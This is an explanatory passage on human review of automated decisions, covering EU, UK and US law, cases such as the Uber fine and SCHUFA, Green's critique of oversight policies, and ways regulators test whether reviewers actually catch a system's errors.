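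An appeal can provide a hearing if it is free, easy to find and quick, and if the person who hears it can change the result. The machine in the earlier example flagged 860 of 10,000 requests. Even if all of those patients objected, doctors would have far fewer cases to hear and more time for each. Patients would also bring facts the machine might lack. The hospital would still need audits to find wrongful renewals, which patients rarely appeal.

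People mostly need to decide questions of value earlier, when they choose the machine's goals and thresholds, and again when a case doesn't fit. A hospital could let any patient or staff member send an unusual case to a doctor. It should also publish how it weighs unsafe renewals against delays, so that patients can object to the policy as well as to particular decisions.

An appeal can't help someone a weapon has already killed, or give back a month spent in jail. When a decision takes effect immediately and can't be undone, the hearing has to come first, and someone has to be able to refuse. Many decisions about life, freedom and force, the areas Leo XIV named, are like this. Even in these areas, he wanted more than a person at the controls. In the Vatican's text of his speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he also called for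 independent supervision and for ways to examine decisions, challenge them and remedy the harm.

Even where a person must take part in every decision, the extra errors matter. If a judge's review of an algorithm sends more harmless people to jail, the safeguard harms the people it is supposed to protect. A court can reduce that harm by giving the judge time, a hearing with the defendant and regular feedback on her overrides. It could also let her release people the algorithm would jail, but not jail people it would release. Her mistakes could then put the public at risk, but they could not send any additional defendants to jail.

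## What does the law require of the human in the loop?

The law already requires human involvement in many automated decisions. The rules mostly specify what reviewers must know, what they may change and when they must act. Few require anyone to check whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

### Solely automated decisions in EU law

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for letting software shut drivers out of their accounts. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. No human reviewed the decisions, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million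 euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed.

The Dutch authority applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Article 13, which covers what organisations must tell people about the use of their data, and Article 22, which covers automated decisions.

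Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. This covers automatic loan refusals but not film recommendations. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, so a prescription renewal system would normally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

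Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". European regulators ruled out "fabricating human involvement" in their guidelines, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. In a separate case in 2023, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the dismissal of several drivers for fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal thought the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown how qualified they were.

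The SCHUFA case concerned who makes the decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay a loan. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided. But according to the German court that referred the case, the bank refused the loan almost every time the score was low. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the Dutch parliament's summary, Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on such a score, even if a person takes the final decision.

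The Court wanted to prevent a gap in people's protection. Only the agency, which had calculated the score, could explain it, but the agency would have had no duty to do so because it hadn't made the bank's decision.

After this judgment, an organisation has to consider what determines the result as well as who signs it. What determines the result can be difficult to establish, because a loan officer who studies every file and finds the score nearly always right will refuse about as many low scorers as one who never opens a file.

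### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the person's abilities. Under Article 14, a company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and
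- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Laws rarely mention a psychological bias by name, but awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy. The physicians in Pakistan who reviewed advice from ChatGPT had all taken a course on evaluating AI output, yet those who saw planted errors still scored lower. The developer can put a warning on the screen, but it has little control over the conditions that encourage the bias, such as how many cases a hospital requires a doctor to review in an hour.

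A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, though these are among the uses where a false match does the most harm.

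The second checker may add little, because face recognition software picks out people who look alike and both checkers will probably make the same mistakes. A second check also loses some true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and their mistakes are independent, the two together will reject 19%.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that two people who judge a case at the same time, each unaware of the other's view, are less open to bias than two who judge it in turn.

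These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU who object to an automated decision will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

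### Britain allows more and adds safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The new rules, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". In most cases, an organisation may now let a machine make significant decisions alone. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

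The old approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. They need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law. A British prescription renewal service would therefore gain little from the reform.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone assessing human involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which kinds of involvement count. They could demand evidence that review works, or accept very little review.

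Different standards apply to the security services and the police. The restrictions don't apply to an intelligence agency's decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it, apparently even if nobody uses that opportunity. The police can skip the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, and their involvement must be meaningful.

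The British rules also give employers a reason to describe a weak reviewer as a meaningful one. An employer who rejects job applicants by machine alone has to tell them so and hear their objections, but these duties don't apply if the employer adds a meaningful reviewer. Applicants might be better off with an openly automated decision and a good appeal than with a weak review.

Much will depend on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. It published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. For recruitment, the legal publisher Chambers advises employers that a person must be able to influence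 the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

### American rules and the clinician's signature

California's privacy agency has made rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the machine's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. It can often offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out.

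An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that substantially helps a person decide, but the agency removed that provision. The rules are therefore probably narrower than EU law after SCHUFA. If a bank's loan officer analyses each file but nearly always follows the score, the bank might fall outside California's rules, while the score could still count as an automated decision in the EU.

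Several states go further for health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other licensed professional who is competent in the condition must decide after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Texas, Maryland and Nebraska have passed related laws.

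Most of these laws still let software approve a claim by itself, as New Zealand's accident insurer planned to allow. Utah's waiver lets software approve prescription renewals, although approving a renewal is more dangerous than refusing one.

A clinician can sign a denial without giving it much thought. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures. A duty to exercise independent judgment would prohibit such quick review, but a regulator who sees only signed denials can't tell how long the doctor spent on each. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to plans in which employers pay for their workers' care directly, and these plans cover most Americans with insurance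 through a job.

There is no comparable international rule for weapons. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

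### Green's case against human oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Emphasise that people keep their discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's child-welfare tool |
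| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Much of the evidence resembles that in earlier sections, but some comes from officials at work. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. In experiments, seeing a risk score also led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A judge who is supposed to balance the score against the factors it omits may therefore fail to do so without noticing.

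The second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, when sentencing. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion and a list of written warnings to address those doubts. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change one. The contradiction may be less stark, since appeal courts often ask whether a possible mistake affected the result. But the ruling gives later judges little guidance on how much weight a score deserves.

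Oversight also gives an organisation someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the technology companies involved blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If 96 of every 100 matches are false and an officer correctly rejects 90% of those, the officer will still pursue about ten wrongly matched people and at most four correctly matched ones. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible, because they chose to use the system.

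The EDPS came to similar conclusions in September 2025. Its paper sets out a dozen false assumptions about oversight, including the following:

- a system will hand over control when a case is beyond it,
- the person has real authority to overrule it, and the controls to do so,
- explanations make oversight better,
- the person's intentions fit the job, and
- oversight can make up for a defective system.

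People with formal authority to override an algorithm may not be free to use it, as happened in Poland's job centres. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check any corrections and that staff would have to explain them.

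A reviewer may also have the power to intervene but not want to use it. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. None of the laws described above requires checking whether reviewers are willing to intervene. The EDPS suggests that organisations should treat a system as if it operated alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA, though the EDPS says it isn't interpreting the law.

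Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow faulty scores, and experienced physicians resisted a persuasive but wrong AI diagnosis of skin conditions. Green mentions the Allegheny study but thinks the rest of the evidence outweighs it. The results as a whole support the more modest claim that nobody should assume human review works in a particular setting until someone has tested it there, and that is enough to justify most of his proposals.

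### Evidence before adoption

Under Green's alternative, a government agency has to justify using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision before it does so. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should decide mostly or entirely alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

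An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm would also have to show that they can do it. Green recommends experiments with members of the public first, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will do the job. The agency would keep monitoring those professionals after it adopts the algorithm. It would also publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires the city council's approval before city departments can use surveillance technology.

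Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what a published justification might prevent. From 2016 to 2019 the government sent welfare recipients automated demands for money. It estimated their earnings by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, although many had worked irregularly. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts, but the EDPS notes that targets rewarded the number of notices they issued. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Better checking would not have made the method sound, but a published justification could have exposed the flaw before anyone received a demand.

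However, the same procedure would delay a good system. Suppose doctors decide 10,000 renewals a year and make 1,200 errors, while the machine and a careful reviewer would make 296. A year of experiments and public hearings would result in 904 avoidable errors. Even with the poor reviewer from the earlier example, who raises the machine's 400 errors to 488, patients would be far better off than they are now. The agency would need good evidence about the machine before adopting it, but could find out afterwards whether the reviewer helps.

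But if the agency relies on the reviewer to make the system acceptable, it should have proof in advance of what share of the errors the reviewer catches. The earlier machine was such a system, because its 1,500 errors made it worse than the doctors unless they caught enough of them. The law could reasonably require more evidence about review the more the case for the system depends on it.

Testing also takes the most work where the machine is most accurate. To observe about 100 errors, an agency must examine roughly 2,400 decisions if the machine errs in 4% of cases and 9,600 if it errs in 1%. Planting errors would reduce the work, but a small town might still be unable to afford a proper study. It couldn't simply use a city's results, since Green himself points out that people's use of an algorithm depends on local details. Results from experiments with the public may not apply to professionals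 either, since experience mattered so much in some of the medical studies.

Another problem is that Green's default is human decision-making, which nobody has to justify. If agencies also had to publish the error rates of their present methods, the public could compare them with the AI's.

### How regulators test for meaningful involvement

The most practical guidance comes from the Dutch data protection authority, which issued a consultation draft in March 2025. The draft consists largely of questions for an organisation to ask about its reviewers, such as whether they have information the algorithm lacks and how many cases they must finish in a day. The final version followed in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

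In one of its examples, a fraud detection system may react to an unusually large sum that a person would recognise as a misplaced comma. It may also treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is kept secret for her protection. In another, a manager sees at once that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct it in the system.

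The draft also suggests ways to check whether review is working. An organisation can

- count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output,
- have them decide some cases before they see that output,
- mix people whom the algorithm didn't select in with those it flagged, or
- plant misleading data or wrong outputs and see whether reviewers notice, which the authority calls mystery shopping.

Counting rejections is the easiest of these and the least informative. In the running example, a doctor who overrides exactly the 400 wrong decisions agrees with the machine 96% of the time, and so does one who reverses 400 decisions at random. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises doubts about their independence, and it may well, but careful review could produce a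 similar rate. A regulator who treats high agreement as a sign of token review could also push reviewers into overriding good decisions.

Planted errors are more useful because they show what share of errors a reviewer catches. An organisation also has to check the reviewer's overrides, or it might reward someone who objects to everything. The Dutch authority adds that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, so they need to know they won't be punished for honest mistakes.

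### Proof that review works

The next table compares what each set of rules requires of the reviewer with what it requires by way of evidence.

| Rules | What the reviewer needs | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | authority, competence and all relevant data | none, but the organisation must be able to show that her involvement was real |
| AI Act, Article 14 | the ability to understand, override and stop the system | the developer documents its oversight measures, with no required catch rate |
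| UK Act of 2025 | "meaningful" involvement | none so far, though ministers could require it |
| California's privacy rules | knowledge, analysis and authority | none |
| State insurance laws | a clinical qualification and, in some states, independent judgment | none |
| Green's proposal | whatever the tests show to be effective | required before adoption |

All the laws in the table require more than a person's presence, and a company that employs someone just to click "confirm" would break most of them. But a hospital could probably comply by using a qualified doctor who has enough time, reads each file and is free to disagree with the machine, even if she catches none of its errors.

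The AI Act provides the best basis for a stricter standard, because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. Regulators could interpret this to mean that oversight must work in practice and ask for catch rates and false override rates, at least where the developer or user relies on human review to make the system safe. They have until December 2027 to decide what evidence they will accept.
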